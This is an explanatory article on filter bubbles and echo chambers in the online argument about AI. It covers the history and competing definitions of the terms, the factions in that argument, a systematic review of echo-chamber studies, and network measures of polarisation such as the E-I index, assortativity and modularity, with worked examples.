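# Filter bubbles and echo chambers in online discussion of AI: definitions, measurements and evidence

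## Social media feeds and the online argument about AI

Filter bubbles and echo chambers are two explanations for why people online might hear mostly from those who agree with them. A filter bubble forms when automated personalisation narrows the information a person sees, because a search engine or social network guesses what they want and leaves out the rest. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views like their own, whatever brought them together. Scholars dispute both definitions. Most research on them concerns party politics, but commentators now apply both to the argument over artificial intelligence, where artists, programmers, investors and people who fear human extinction post about each other every day.

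### How a feed works

On X (formerly Twitter) and Bluesky, a user's feed is a scrolling list that includes posts from the accounts they follow. Users can like a post to signal approval or repost it to their own followers. They can also mention another account by naming it in a post or replying to it, which alerts its owner. People mostly repost things they agree with, but they often reply to opponents, in many cases to argue. A map of reposts can therefore look quite different from a map of mentions among the same users.

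What users see also depends on how the feed selects and orders posts. A chronological feed shows everything from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An algorithmic feed draws on a larger pool that usually includes posts by accounts the user does not follow. The algorithm estimates how likely the user is to like, answer or linger on each post and puts the likeliest at the top. It then records what the user does and adjusts its later estimates.

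A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two kinds of narrowing. Suppose that 40 in every 100 posts about image generators on a platform favour them. An illustrator follows mostly other illustrators, and only 10 in every 100 of their posts about image generators are favourable. A chronological feed will show the illustrator those 10 in 100. If an algorithm has learned that the illustrator scrolls past favourable posts, and shows each of them half as often as the others, their share falls to about 5 in 100. If the illustrator instead often argues with favourable posts, an algorithm that counts replies as interest might show them twice as often, which would raise their share to about 18 in 100. The illustrator's choice of whom to follow lowers the share from 40 to 10 in 100, a larger change than the algorithm makes in either direction.

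Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be connected more often than they would be by chance. Selective exposure is the tendency to choose content one already agrees with. Homophily need not involve any wish to avoid disagreement. Illustrators, for example, follow other illustrators because they like drawings, and as a result they also see opinions about image generators that they already share. The make-up of a feed does not determine what its owner takes in, so researchers separate exposure (what appears on the screen) from attention (what the person chooses to read) and engagement (what the person likes or shares).

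Reddit users post and comment in subreddits, communities devoted to a subject, each with its own moderators and norms. Readers vote posts up or down, which affects how many people see them. Someone who joins a subreddit for opponents of AI has chosen both the topic and the people discussing it before any algorithm selects posts for them.

### From the "Daily Me" to the filter bubble

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, presented personalised news as a benefit to readers in his 1995 book *Being Digital*. He described a newspaper that software would compile for a single reader and called it "The Daily Me". Elon University keeps the passage in a database of early predictions about the internet. Negroponte thought a reader might pay the *Boston Globe* more for ten well-chosen pages than for a hundred, but might prefer a "Daily Us" on Sundays, full of things they hadn't asked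 for. Readers could turn personalisation up or down with a knob and use a slider to move stories about public affairs politically from left to right. Because readers would control these settings, one-sided news would be their own choice.

The worry about echo chambers comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) collected experiments showing that when people who lean the same way discuss a question, they tend to end up leaning further that way. Opponents of the minimum wage, for example, are likely to oppose it more after talking to one another. Sunstein gave two reasons, neither of which requires anyone to be irrational. People adjust what they say, and sometimes what they think, to keep their standing in the group and their picture of themselves. And most of the arguments in a group that leans one way favor that side, so each member mostly hears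 new reasons for the view they came with.

Sunstein expected the internet to make matters worse, because the effect grows when people speak anonymously and when something draws attention to their membership of a group. The direct evidence was thin and came largely from one study, in which three-person groups chose a marketing manager from three candidates. The experimenters designed the CVs so that one applicant fitted best, then gave each member only part of the information. Almost no group chose that applicant. Members shared positive information about the favoured candidate and withheld negative information, and this bias was twice as strong in groups that met online. The study was not about politics, and Sunstein conceded that it was much too early for a confident account of online discussion. James Fishkin's "deliberative opinion polls" were a counter-example. Organisers recruit diverse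 participants and give them material on each side of an issue, and those groups do not systematically move to extremes.

Two years later, in *Republic.com*, Sunstein (2001) combined this argument with Negroponte's idea of a personalized newspaper, describing a reader who sees only the issues that interest them and only the opinions they share. According to *Disease and Cure?*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, Sunstein feared that people would use the Daily Me as an "echo chamber" for views they already held. But in *Democracy and the Internet*, an essay from the same year, Sunstein (2001) granted that the internet was in many ways wonderful for democracy. The benefits Sunstein listed included the chance to talk with like-minded people who live far away, the same activity that had worried Sunstein in 1999.

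In 2011 Pariser, an activist who had run the campaigning group MoveOn, shifted the explanation from readers' choices to algorithms. In *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser argued that companies such as Google and Facebook were already personalising what people saw without asking them or showing how. Pariser defined the bubble in an interview with The Marginalian (2011) as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". In the best-known illustration, which Pariser told to WNYC Studios, two acquaintances searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One saw news of the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other saw stock tips.

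This was an anecdote, and it did not hold up well when others tried something similar. In June 2011 the journalist Jacob Weisberg asked five associates of differing politics to run the same set of political searches, and the results differed only in minor ways, though five people are also too few to prove much. The idea lasted, and it merged with Sunstein's almost at once. Brooke Gladstone, introducing Pariser on WNYC, summed up his book as a claim that the internet forces people into echo chambers.

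### Kinds of polarisation

Sunstein's "group polarisation" is the drift of a like-minded group towards a more extreme position. People who write about social media use "polarisation" for several other things. Opinions are polarised when people's views cluster at opposite ends with few in between. A network is polarised when it divides into groups with few links between them, which researchers call structural polarisation. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing side, as distinct from disagreement with its views.

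Disagreement, separation into clusters and mutual dislike can each occur without the others. Two groups with opposite opinions about AI-generated art can reply to each other all day, forming a dense network of replies. Users who write in Japanese and users who write in Portuguese will form separate clusters even if they agree about everything. People who broadly agree can detest each other over the points where they differ, as some of the critics of AI described below do. A map that shows two clusters of accounts is therefore evidence about links, and showing that the clusters disagree or that their members dislike each other requires further evidence.

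### Who is arguing about AI

The loudest recent argument involves people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. They usually call their field AI safety, or alignment, which means making AI systems do what people want. Their central argument, as Kaste (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, is that the methods that produced systems such as ChatGPT have also made it harder to align an AI's goals with human interests, and that a system cleverer than people might act quickly to wipe them out. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a prominent advocate of this view.

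Their opponents call them "doomers", mostly as a taunt, although some journalists now use the word as a plain description. Kaste put it in quotation marks, while eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, used it as a heading. That heading covers people as different as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would destroy humanity, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most powerful systems.

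Another group of critics focuses on harm that AI already does: biased decisions about jobs, credit and policing, the treatment of workers, environmental damage, and the power of a few companies. They generally use the terms "AI ethics" or "fairness, accountability and transparency". Their disagreement with the safety camp became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a letter calling on laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Researchers who study present harms objected that the letter emphasized speculative dangers and neglected damage the industry was already causing.

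Even the polite names for the two camps in the argument about AI cause offence. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argued that "near-term" can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters those who apply it to themselves. They added that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased police system is not a safety matter for the people it harms. They also doubted that views really divide into two camps, and others have since tried to measure whether they do.

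Accelerationists want AI to develop faster, with little or no regulation. Some call themselves "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. They hold that technology benefits society, and many argue that delay causes deaths that better AI would have prevented. Their best-known voice is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", as quoted in the magazine Prospect, he condemned people who worry about the pace of AI, including those who speak of "tech ethics" and "risk management", for a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and less energy. According to eNCA, this camp calls its opponents a well-financed doomsday "cult" and accuses them of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Critics reply that many accelerationists make their fortunes from the technology.

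Artists and other workers opposed to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, have more immediate complaints. Companies trained their models on artists' work without consent, the models can imitate a person's style, and clients may then stop paying that person. Members of these groups generally call themselves anti-AI. Besides posting, some use tools such as Nightshade, which alters pictures so that they corrupt models trained on them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) noted in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. The largest anti-AI subreddit in their study, r/antiai, received 47,035 posts in the 15 months after its first post in March 2025.

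Their opponents are enthusiastic users of the same tools, who write stories with chatbots or make pictures with image generators and resent the abuse they get for it. They tend to call themselves "pro-AI", and one of their main gathering places is r/DefendingAIArt. Zhang and colleagues list several derogatory names, including "AI bro" for a person who promotes AI, "cogsucker" for somebody attached to a chatbot and "clanker" for the AI system itself. "Slop", for low-quality generated content, began in the same arguments and became Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025.

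These parties overlap. An illustrator can be angry about stolen work and also afraid of extinction, and plenty of people who work in AI safety use chatbots all day. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), an NPR guide to the factions, describes many competing voices and ideologies rather than two clear sides. Researchers often need a simpler scheme and code each post or community as for AI, against it, or neither. This can put communities with little in common under one label. Zhang and colleagues sorted 21 subreddits devoted to the conflict into 15 anti-AI, four pro-AI and two mixed. The anti-AI group includes both r/AIDangers, whose name suggests the safety camp's fears, and r/ArtistHate, a forum for artists' grievances.

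### Do the groups talk only to themselves?

Many people who follow arguments about AI suspect that each side talks only to its own members. Bristow and colleagues made a more careful version of this claim, writing that the ethics and alignment communities "in many cases have not substantively interacted" and so tend to talk past one another. The claim is plausible, but they offered it as an observation without measuring it, and it covers researchers in two fields, not the many people who post about AI.

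Examples of contact between opposing sides are easy to find, and most are unfriendly. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, described long threads on X "exposing" people who warn about AI and accusing them of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston, whose article is a polemic, suspected industry insiders and political groups of promoting the attacks. Whoever promoted them, the people who wrote them were clearly paying attention to the other side. On Reddit, both supporters and opponents of AI post regularly in r/aiwars. Judging by its name, members of another forum, r/ShitAIBrosSay, encounter their opponents' opinions as objects of ridicule.

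The more polite exchanges can turn hostile too. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger from AI seriously, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks it may be overstated, to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter that gave reasons for doubting the danger and invited a reply. Alexander (2026) replied with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, in which he called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". The two were in direct contact, and each addressed the other by name in front of a large audience.

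Whether the groups talk only to themselves depends on what counts as talking. Alexander and Pinker would be linked on a map of mentions but probably not on a map of reposts. Neither map would show how many of their followers saw both letters, whether an algorithm showed them the letters, or whether anyone who read both thought differently afterwards. These questions need different kinds of evidence, and researchers have studied them much more for Democrats and Republicans than for people arguing about AI.

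## What counts as a filter bubble or an echo chamber

Nadia, a hypothetical translator, has lost work to machine translation. On X she follows 150 accounts, all critical of AI, in a chronological feed. She still sees enthusiasts' opinions every day, because the critics quote their posts with scornful comments. She thinks that most people who praise AI either make money from it or have never tried to do a job well. She also reads a national newspaper that covers AI from several angles.

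Researchers have defined "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" in several incompatible ways, so they would disagree about whether Nadia lives in either one. Some definitions depend on how her feed came to be one-sided, others on how one-sided it is or on whom she trusts. Many people would treat the two terms as synonyms and apply them to her.

### A supply that software narrows

In Pariser's definition, a filter bubble is caused by personalisation that people did not choose. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues later called this "pre-selected personalization", to distinguish it from the "self-selected" kind, in which people pick what they already like. Nadia is not in a filter bubble by this definition, because she picked every account she follows and her chronological feed shows her everything they post.

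Pariser also used the term for other worries. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, quote passages from his book about "invisible autopropaganda", which feeds people their own ideas, about the loss of chance encounters, and about how easily stories of sex, power and gossip reach readers. A feed full of celebrity scandal would fit the gossip passage without favouring anyone's opinions. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, complained that neither Pariser nor Sunstein defined their terms clearly, so researchers looking for bubbles had to write their own definitions and could not compare their results.

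Michiels, Leysen and colleagues (2022), in *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?*, reviewed this confusion and proposed a testable definition. In their definition, a user is in a technological filter bubble when their recommendations become less varied over time, whether in topic, opinion or anything else, because of choices by those with a stake in the recommendations. Suppose Nadia switches to X's algorithmic feed. In the first month it shows her posts about translation, football, gardening and AI. A year later, because of how the platform ranks posts, it shows her almost nothing but AI. She is now in a filter bubble, even if the posts about AI are evenly split between critics and enthusiasts. If the algorithm had shown her only criticism of AI from the first day, she would not be in one, because the variety of her recommendations would not have decreased. The definition is precise, but it can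 miss the one-sidedness that worried Pariser's readers.

Albert and colleagues, including Michiels, then reviewed what researchers had measured. They found 116 suitable papers and coded them ten at a time, stopping at 40, when new papers no longer added anything to their coding scheme. Some researchers had measured what an algorithm recommended, some what users clicked on or consumed, and some how users' preferences hardened over time. A result about recommendations may not hold for clicks, because Nadia could get varied suggestions and open only the ones that attack AI. Most of the researchers treated the algorithm as the main cause. Far fewer asked how interface design, the available items or editors' decisions contributed.

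Hardening preferences look much the same in a filter bubble and an echo chamber, but Albert and colleagues distinguish the two by cause. A recommender system drives a filter bubble, whereas people create an echo chamber by repeatedly choosing content or company that agrees with them.

Writers also disagree about whether a bubble has to do harm. Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* lists several definitions, including Dahlgren's (2021), "the exclusion of the uninteresting at the expense of democracy", which would not cover personalisation that does not harm democracy. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) describes filter bubbles as not problematic in themselves and proposes "perceptual" ones that would benefit society. Commentators have also extended the terms to chatbots that agree with their users, where there may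 be no group and no selection of posts.

### Groups that reinforce themselves

In Sunstein's account, an echo chamber starts with people's own choices. One-sided arguments and members' concern for their standing in the group then reinforce it. Many network researchers use a similar definition from Cinelli and colleagues, in which repeated contact with like-minded peers or sources reinforces a user's opinion.

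Nadia probably qualifies. Almost everything she reads about AI on X supports her view, and the quoted posts don't change this, because Sunstein's mechanism needs only a lopsided supply of arguments. It is less clear that 150 accounts and one reader make a group, since the people in Sunstein's experiments talked to one another. If Nadia only reads, she gets the lopsided arguments but has no reputation among the critics to protect, so one of Sunstein's two causes of polarisation is missing.

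*A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers most often use the definition from a 2008 book by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella on conservative media in the United States. The book describes an echo chamber as an enclosed media space that can "magnify the messages delivered within it and insulate them from rebuttal". Its main case was the talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh, most of whose listeners never spoke to each other. Limbaugh insulated his messages from rebuttal by attacking the "mainstream media" so consistently that listeners had a reason to dismiss whatever it reported. On this definition, the scornful comments are evidence that Nadia is in an echo chamber, because they reach her together with the enthusiasts' posts and signal how she should interpret them.

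### Distrust of outsiders

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen built on Jamieson and Cappella's work to argue that most writers have confused two different problems. Nguyen calls a network that leaves out relevant voices an "epistemic bubble". The omission can be unintentional. People choose their Facebook friends because they like them, and friends tend to resemble each other, so people who get their news from those friends can miss other views. Nguyen imagines a circle of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics who pass on every development in opera and ballet but never mention that the country is sliding into fascism. Filter bubbles are one kind of epistemic bubble, and a neighbourhood where everybody votes the same way can be another.

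Epistemic bubbles also make people too confident. Someone who chooses advisers for their belief in the Paleo diet learns nothing when they all recommend it, but may still take their agreement as evidence. Nguyen thinks such bubbles are fragile because their members have no particular reason to reject outsiders they meet.

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders. Members must accept certain core beliefs, including reasons to distrust outsiders. Contact with outsiders can even strengthen such a community. In Nguyen's hypothetical example, a cult leader teaches that alien ghosts control everyone outside the cult and will call its members lunatics. When outsiders do call them lunatics, the prediction comes true and the leader looks more reliable. In a real case, members of an online forum believed that powerful Democrats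 ran a child trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant in Washington. One member went in with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police, and forum members decided that he was a paid actor.

Nguyen argues that the overlap in the news sites that liberals and conservatives visit is evidence only against epistemic bubbles, since a person can read the other side every day and believe none of it. Nguyen was responding to several researchers who had cited this overlap to argue that echo chambers hardly exist.

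Nadia may be in an epistemic bubble even though her feed includes posts by AI enthusiasts. The critics she follows choose which of those posts to quote, and they have an incentive to choose the silliest. If the best arguments for AI never reach her, her coverage is inadequate and she is in an epistemic bubble.

Her distrust suggests that she is in an echo chamber as well, though two further conditions apply. The distrust has to be part of the group's shared beliefs, so it would not count if Nadia formed it alone after an agency replaced her with software and lied about it. She also has to distrust outsiders because they are outsiders, regardless of their merits. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have had good reason to distrust most of the people around them. Similarly, if most of the accounts that the critics quote do belong to paid promoters, Nadia's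 low opinion of them is sensible. A researcher would have to find out whether she is right about them before deciding whether she is in an echo chamber, and a map of her network would not show that.

Alatawi and colleagues combine the two conditions that Nguyen separated. In their echo chamber, users interact only with opinions that support their own, and they also exclude and discredit other views. Nadia meets the condition about discrediting. Whether she meets the other depends on whether reading an enthusiast's post underneath an insult counts as interacting with it. If it does, this definition excludes her and most of the communities Nguyen had in mind, which thrive on contact with their opponents. Some researchers, by contrast, treat conflict with outsiders as the defining feature of an echo chamber.

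### Near-total closure

Bruns, a media researcher, thinks both terms have done more harm than good. In *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019), he argued that the images of chambers and bubbles "conjure up hermetically sealed spaces" where only like-minded people meet and only approved information circulates. He considered such spaces highly improbable.

Bruns's article from the same year offers minimal definitions. An echo chamber forms when a group of people prefer to connect with each other, for example by following or friending, to the exclusion of outsiders. A filter bubble forms when they prefer to communicate with each other, for example through comments and mentions, also to the exclusion of outsiders. Unusually, neither definition mentions algorithms. Bruns does not count a mild preference for similar people, since the internet has always attracted users by letting them find others who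 share their interests, and vulnerable minorities often need such places. To be cut off, he argues, people would have to seek out those who agree with them and also avoid everyone who might introduce another view.

Bruns cites several findings to show how rarely this happens. An analysis of Facebook for the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* before the German election of 2017 found that followers of the main parties met on pages about news, entertainment and sport, except for followers of the far-right AfD, who concentrated on posts against migrants. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 23 per cent of American Facebook users and 17 per cent of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. Bruns also notes that readers of white supremacist websites were more likely than ordinary news users to visit the *New York Times*. He concludes that these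 readers hold extreme views but "do not exist in a filter bubble by any definition". This evidence all comes from party politics and general social media use.

Under a literal reading of the minimal definition, Nadia is in an echo chamber on X because of the accounts she follows. She is not in one by Bruns's fuller test, because she reads a newspaper and sees what her opponents write. If she sometimes replies to them, she is not in a filter bubble by his definition either. Bruns writes in his summary of the book that the people most likely to be in a filter bubble are among the keenest followers of mainstream media, which they read critically.

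Bruns and Nguyen therefore reach opposite verdicts on much the same person. Bruns thinks the hyperpartisan who reads the *New York Times* shows that the bubble is a myth, while Nguyen would expect that reader to be in an echo chamber. They disagree less about how people behave. Bruns thinks the filter that matters is "in our heads", and he observes that conspiracy theorists take a denial from the people they suspect as confirmation. Nguyen describes the same reaction and regards it as the echo chamber's main defence. Much of the dispute is about terminology, although Nguyen gives more weight to the community that taught its members whom to distrust.

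### How 129 studies came to different conclusions

Differences of definition also affect what researchers report. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why the literature disagrees about whether echo chambers exist. They searched six databases for research published up to the end of 2023 that mentioned echo chambers or filter bubbles together with social media in general or the name of a platform. They left out search terms such as "selective exposure", which returned more than 10,000 results. From 1,706 records, they kept 129 peer-reviewed quantitative studies in English. A second person independently coded 19 of these, and agreement between the two coders was substantial (0.66 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement).

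Hartmann and colleagues treated "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" as one construct because researchers use the terms interchangeably. They sorted the studies by how researchers understood that construct. Some researchers studied homophily, the tendency of people to cluster with others who think alike. Some studied content exposure, the variety of material that reaches a person. Others studied individual behaviour, such as selective exposure, or group behaviour, such as collectively unfriending dissenters. Very few used anything like Nguyen's idea of a gap in trust.

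Of the 129 studies, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Hartmann and colleagues concluded that the overall findings favour the echo chamber hypothesis. But these counts don't settle the dispute over what an echo chamber is. The 76 studies count as support because they found users clustered around shared beliefs or attributes, and Bruns would not accept a cluster as an echo chamber unless its members were also cut off from everyone else.

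The results also followed the method. The table shows the four main methods in the review, with what each usually measured and found.

| Method | Studies | What researchers usually measured | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational analysis of platform data | 85 | Who connects with whom, within a group or on one platform | Echo chambers exist |
| Surveys | 20 | What people say they see, often across all their media | Mixed, or little sign of them |
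| Experiments | 10 | Individual behaviour and the effect of recommendations | Unclear |
| Mixed methods | 6 | One platform, with survey answers added to platform data | Mixed |

The entry for experiments is unclear because Hartmann and colleagues write in one passage that most experiments found echo chambers and in another that experiments tended to be inconclusive.

In a typical computational study, researchers download posts or follows from a platform, draw a network of users, and run an algorithm that finds groups whose members interact more with each other than with everyone else. They then check whether the members of each group share an opinion. This procedure would almost certainly put Nadia in a cluster of critics. If a survey asked her how often she comes across views that differ from her own, she could truthfully answer "every day". Both results would be accurate, but researchers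 would publish the first as evidence of echo chambers and the second as evidence against them.

Each method is also biased in a predictable direction. Computational studies over-represent very active and committed users and miss offline sources such as printed newspapers. Researchers sometimes infer people's politics from their position in a network and then use those politics to explain the network, which is circular. Survey respondents forget what they saw, and may exaggerate the variety of their reading because variety sounds admirable. Terren and Borge's earlier review of 55 studies found the same split, with echo chambers in platform data and none in people's own reports.

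Even within one platform, the type of link between users that researchers study can change whether they find an echo chamber. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of the Catalan parliament on Twitter that found separate camps in one network of relations but not in the retweet network. Another group found that reposting on the Chinese platform Weibo was associated with polarisation, and commenting with consensus.

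Fifty-four of the studies covered the United States, and no other country had more than ten. Studies from the United States and Britain supported the hypothesis more often than studies from Germany, France or the Netherlands. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that echo chambers appear mostly where society is already divided, and that the division may produce the clusters rather than result from them. They also noted that studies of Facebook and Twitter mostly supported the hypothesis, while studies of Reddit often found little evidence outside particular subreddits. Researchers chose platforms largely because their data was easy to get, so the review has little on TikTok or WhatsApp.

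The disputes that Hartmann and colleagues describe concern elections, vaccines, climate change and conspiracy theories, so their conclusions apply to the argument about AI only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect, since many of the studies behind them examined two opposed camps and the argument about AI has several. The lesson about method carries over more safely, so researchers who map reposts about AI should expect to find clusters, and those who ask people what they have seen should expect reports of disagreement.

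### Too strict or too loose

Critics often object that Bruns's standard makes the hypothesis trivially false. If reading one newspaper or getting one hostile reply means a person is not in an echo chamber, then hardly anyone with a phone has ever been in one, and no research was needed to show it. Bruns reasonably answers that the standard should be strict because politicians and journalists made such large claims, blaming bubbles for Brexit and the election of Donald Trump and saying that voters could no longer hear the other side. Those claims require evidence that voters were close to isolated.

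Loose definitions, by contrast, include too much. Carey and Ventham (2025), in *There is no fresh air*, argue that existing definitions, including Nguyen's, apply so widely that everyone is in many echo chambers at once, and that people with limited time and knowledge need echo chambers to get anything done. Nguyen's own examples lend this some support, since they range from opponents of vaccination to followers of particular diets, CrossFit enthusiasts and certain academic subdisciplines. Nguyen also admits to distrusting, on any social or moral question, anyone who favours therapy to change people's sexual orientation. A group of friends who shared that rule would have a core belief that discredits outsiders, but most readers would not think worse of them for it.

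A loose definition can still be testable. In *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don't Reflect Our Media Environment*, Dubois and Renna (2023) use one that covers people who primarily receive information, and connect with others, in ways that confirm their beliefs, whether through algorithms or their own choices. This can be tested because "primarily" refers to a proportion, which could turn out to be high or low. Even with this loose definition, they conclude that neither metaphor describes most people's experience.

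It makes sense to match the strictness of the definition to the effect being explained. Nguyen's worry about false confidence applies whenever most voices in a feed agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. The claim that people have never heard an opposing argument requires a feed that excludes nearly all opposing views. Nadia hears mostly from critics, but she does sometimes meet an enthusiast. It is harder to find out whether she would dismiss a good argument because an enthusiast made it. A researcher could show people like her an argument in favour of AI, attributed to a critic for half of them and to an enthusiast for the rest, and compare how many in each half were persuaded. Hartmann and colleagues found hardly any work that treated echo chambers as a matter of trust.

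## Measuring how far users are separated into camps

After sorting a network's users into groups, researchers calculate how often links cross between groups. This calculation is simple, and most of the disagreement between studies comes from earlier choices about which posts to collect, what counts as a link and who belongs to which group.

### Building the network

A researcher usually starts by searching a platform for keywords or hashtags. Chen and colleagues (2020) followed 317 hashtags on Finnish Twitter between March and July 2019, when Finland held two elections, and built a separate network for each of six political parties and five issues in *Polarization of Climate Politics Results from Partisan Sorting*. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021) note in *Separating Polarization from Noise* that mixing unrelated topics in one network lowers the polarization score, however divided people are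 on each topic. A search for "AI" would mix arguments about stolen artwork with arguments about human extinction, and two people can agree on one and disagree on the other.

The researcher then decides which interaction counts as a link. Chen and colleagues linked two users if one had retweeted the other's posts on the topic without adding a comment, because most people retweet what they agree with. Other researchers use follows, mentions or replies. Salloum and colleagues consider their methods suitable only when a link signals something positive, such as friendship or agreement, and retweets sometimes do not. *Polarization on social media* (2025), an analysis of tweets about COVID-19 vaccination, describes people retweeting claims to criticise them as well as to support them. In that analysis, the distance between two users in the retweet network was a poor indicator of how similar their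 language was.

Some researchers assign users to camps by stance. They label a sample of posts by hand as for, against or neutral, train software to label the rest, and give each user the position most of their posts take. This is slow and leaves many people without a camp because they posted only once or never took a clear position.

Other studies use community detection, in which an algorithm finds the camps from the links between users alone. Chen and colleagues used METIS, a program that divides users into two groups with as few links as possible between them. It works in any language, but it returns two groups whether or not anyone disagrees, and the groups may differ in something other than opinion. In *Multifaceted polarisation and information reliability in climate change discussions on social media*, Bassolas, Massachs and colleagues (2024) found strong separation in tweets about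 COP27, the 2022 United Nations climate conference. They suspected that language explained some of it, since some of the largest communities wrote in English and others in Portuguese.

METIS also needs a rule about group size, because otherwise the split with the fewest crossing links just cuts off a single user who has one link. But a rule that forces equal halves can divide the larger camp, so that agreement among its members looks like agreement between opponents. Chen and colleagues allowed splits as uneven as 3 to 7. That may suit Finnish politics, but it would fail on a platform where 95 per cent of the people posting about AI were critics, because the smaller group would have to contain at least 30 per cent of the users, most of them also critics.

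### Five formulas

Once every user has a camp, the researcher can calculate a score. The E-I index, which Krackhardt and Stern introduced in 1988, compares external links, which cross between camps, with internal links, which do not:

E-I index = (external links − internal links) ÷ all links

It is −1 when no links cross and +1 when all of them do.

Chen and colleagues devised the adaptive E-I index, or AEI, for camps of unequal size. It uses densities instead of counts. The density inside a camp is the number of links among its members divided by the number of pairs of members who could have linked, and the density between camps works the same way. If *a* and *b* are the densities inside the two camps and *c* is the density between them, then:

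AEI = (a + b − 2c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

The AEI rises as the camps separate, while the E-I index falls. When the camps are the same size, the two numbers differ only in sign.

Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, proposed a measure called assortativity, which allows for how active each camp is. Let W be the share of links that stay within a camp, and let R be the share that would stay within a camp if users kept the same number of links but chose their partners at random. Each link has two ends, so the researcher finds R by squaring each camp's share of all the link ends and adding the squares. Then:

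assortativity = (W − R) ÷ (1 − R)

The result is 0 for random mixing and 1 when no links cross. Modularity, which many community-detection algorithms try to make as large as possible, is the top half of the same fraction:

modularity = W − R

*Interior–Boundary Assortativity Profiles on Networks and Applications to SIS Epidemic Dynamics* (2026) gives the general form of this relation, which holds for any fixed division into camps. With two camps, modularity cannot exceed 0.5, and its maximum is lower when one camp has most of the links.

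James Coleman's homophily index, from 1958, gives each camp its own score. Let S be the share of a camp's outgoing links that go to its own members, and P the share that would do so if they chose at random from all the other users. In the version that netseg's *Coleman's Homophily Index* sets out for users of that software package:

Coleman's index = (S − P) ÷ (1 − P) if S is at least as large as P

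Coleman's index = (S − P) ÷ P if S is smaller than P

A score of 1 means that all of the camp's outgoing links go to its own members, and −1 means that none do, according to the same package's RDocumentation entry (2025).

### When one camp is tiny

A hypothetical network of 1,000 people arguing about AI consists of either two camps of 500, or a camp of 950 critics and a camp of 50 enthusiasts. In the columns headed "no preference", any two users are equally likely to link. In the other columns, two users in the same camp are four times as likely to link as two users in opposite camps.

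| Measure | 500 and 500, no preference | 950 and 50, no preference | 500 and 500, fourfold preference | 950 and 50, fourfold preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-I index | 0 | −0.81 | −0.60 | −0.95 |
| AEI | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Assortativity | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Modularity | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Coleman's index, critics | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Coleman's index, enthusiasts | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

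The E-I index is −0.81 for the lopsided network even though nobody in it prefers their own side, because nearly all possible pairs, and therefore nearly all links, are between two critics. Chen and colleagues created the AEI to avoid this problem, and in the table it depends only on how strongly users prefer their own side.

Assortativity has the opposite fault, as it understates people's preference for their own group when one group is small. *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (Karimi and Oliveira, 2022) reports that in generated networks with a fixed preference for one's own group, assortativity fell from 0.6 towards 0 as the minority shrank. On GitHub, a site where programmers collaborate, women were 6 per cent of users and assortativity by gender was 0.04, close to random mixing. Karimi and Oliveira corrected for group size by dividing each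 share of links by the sizes of the two groups it joined, and the figure rose to about 0.15. The correction can also remove a trend, as it did among computer scientists who wrote papers together. Their assortativity appeared to rise between 1980 and 2010, but the corrected figure stayed at about 0.15. The share of women almost doubled, from 11 to 21 per cent, while the preference hardly changed.

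The AEI is not always the best choice for a lopsided network, though. It suits a researcher who wants to know whether people prefer their own side, but one who wants to know whether people mostly encounter their own side needs the plain percentages for each camp. In the last column of the table, 83 per cent of the enthusiasts' links still go to critics, because there are 19 critics for every enthusiast. Critics have 99 per cent of their links with one another, so only the critics mostly encounter their own side.

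The AEI also becomes erratic when a camp is very small. Suppose there are 995 critics with 3,000 links among them, five enthusiasts, and 20 links between the camps. If none of the enthusiasts are linked to each other, the AEI is −0.14, which suggests slightly more contact between the camps than within them. A single link between two enthusiasts raises it to 0.86, because five people form only ten pairs, so one link gives them a density of 0.1, far higher than any other in the network. This can happen on any platform where nearly everybody who posts about AI is on one side, so the size of the smaller camp needs checking before anyone compares AEI scores, including those for Bluesky.

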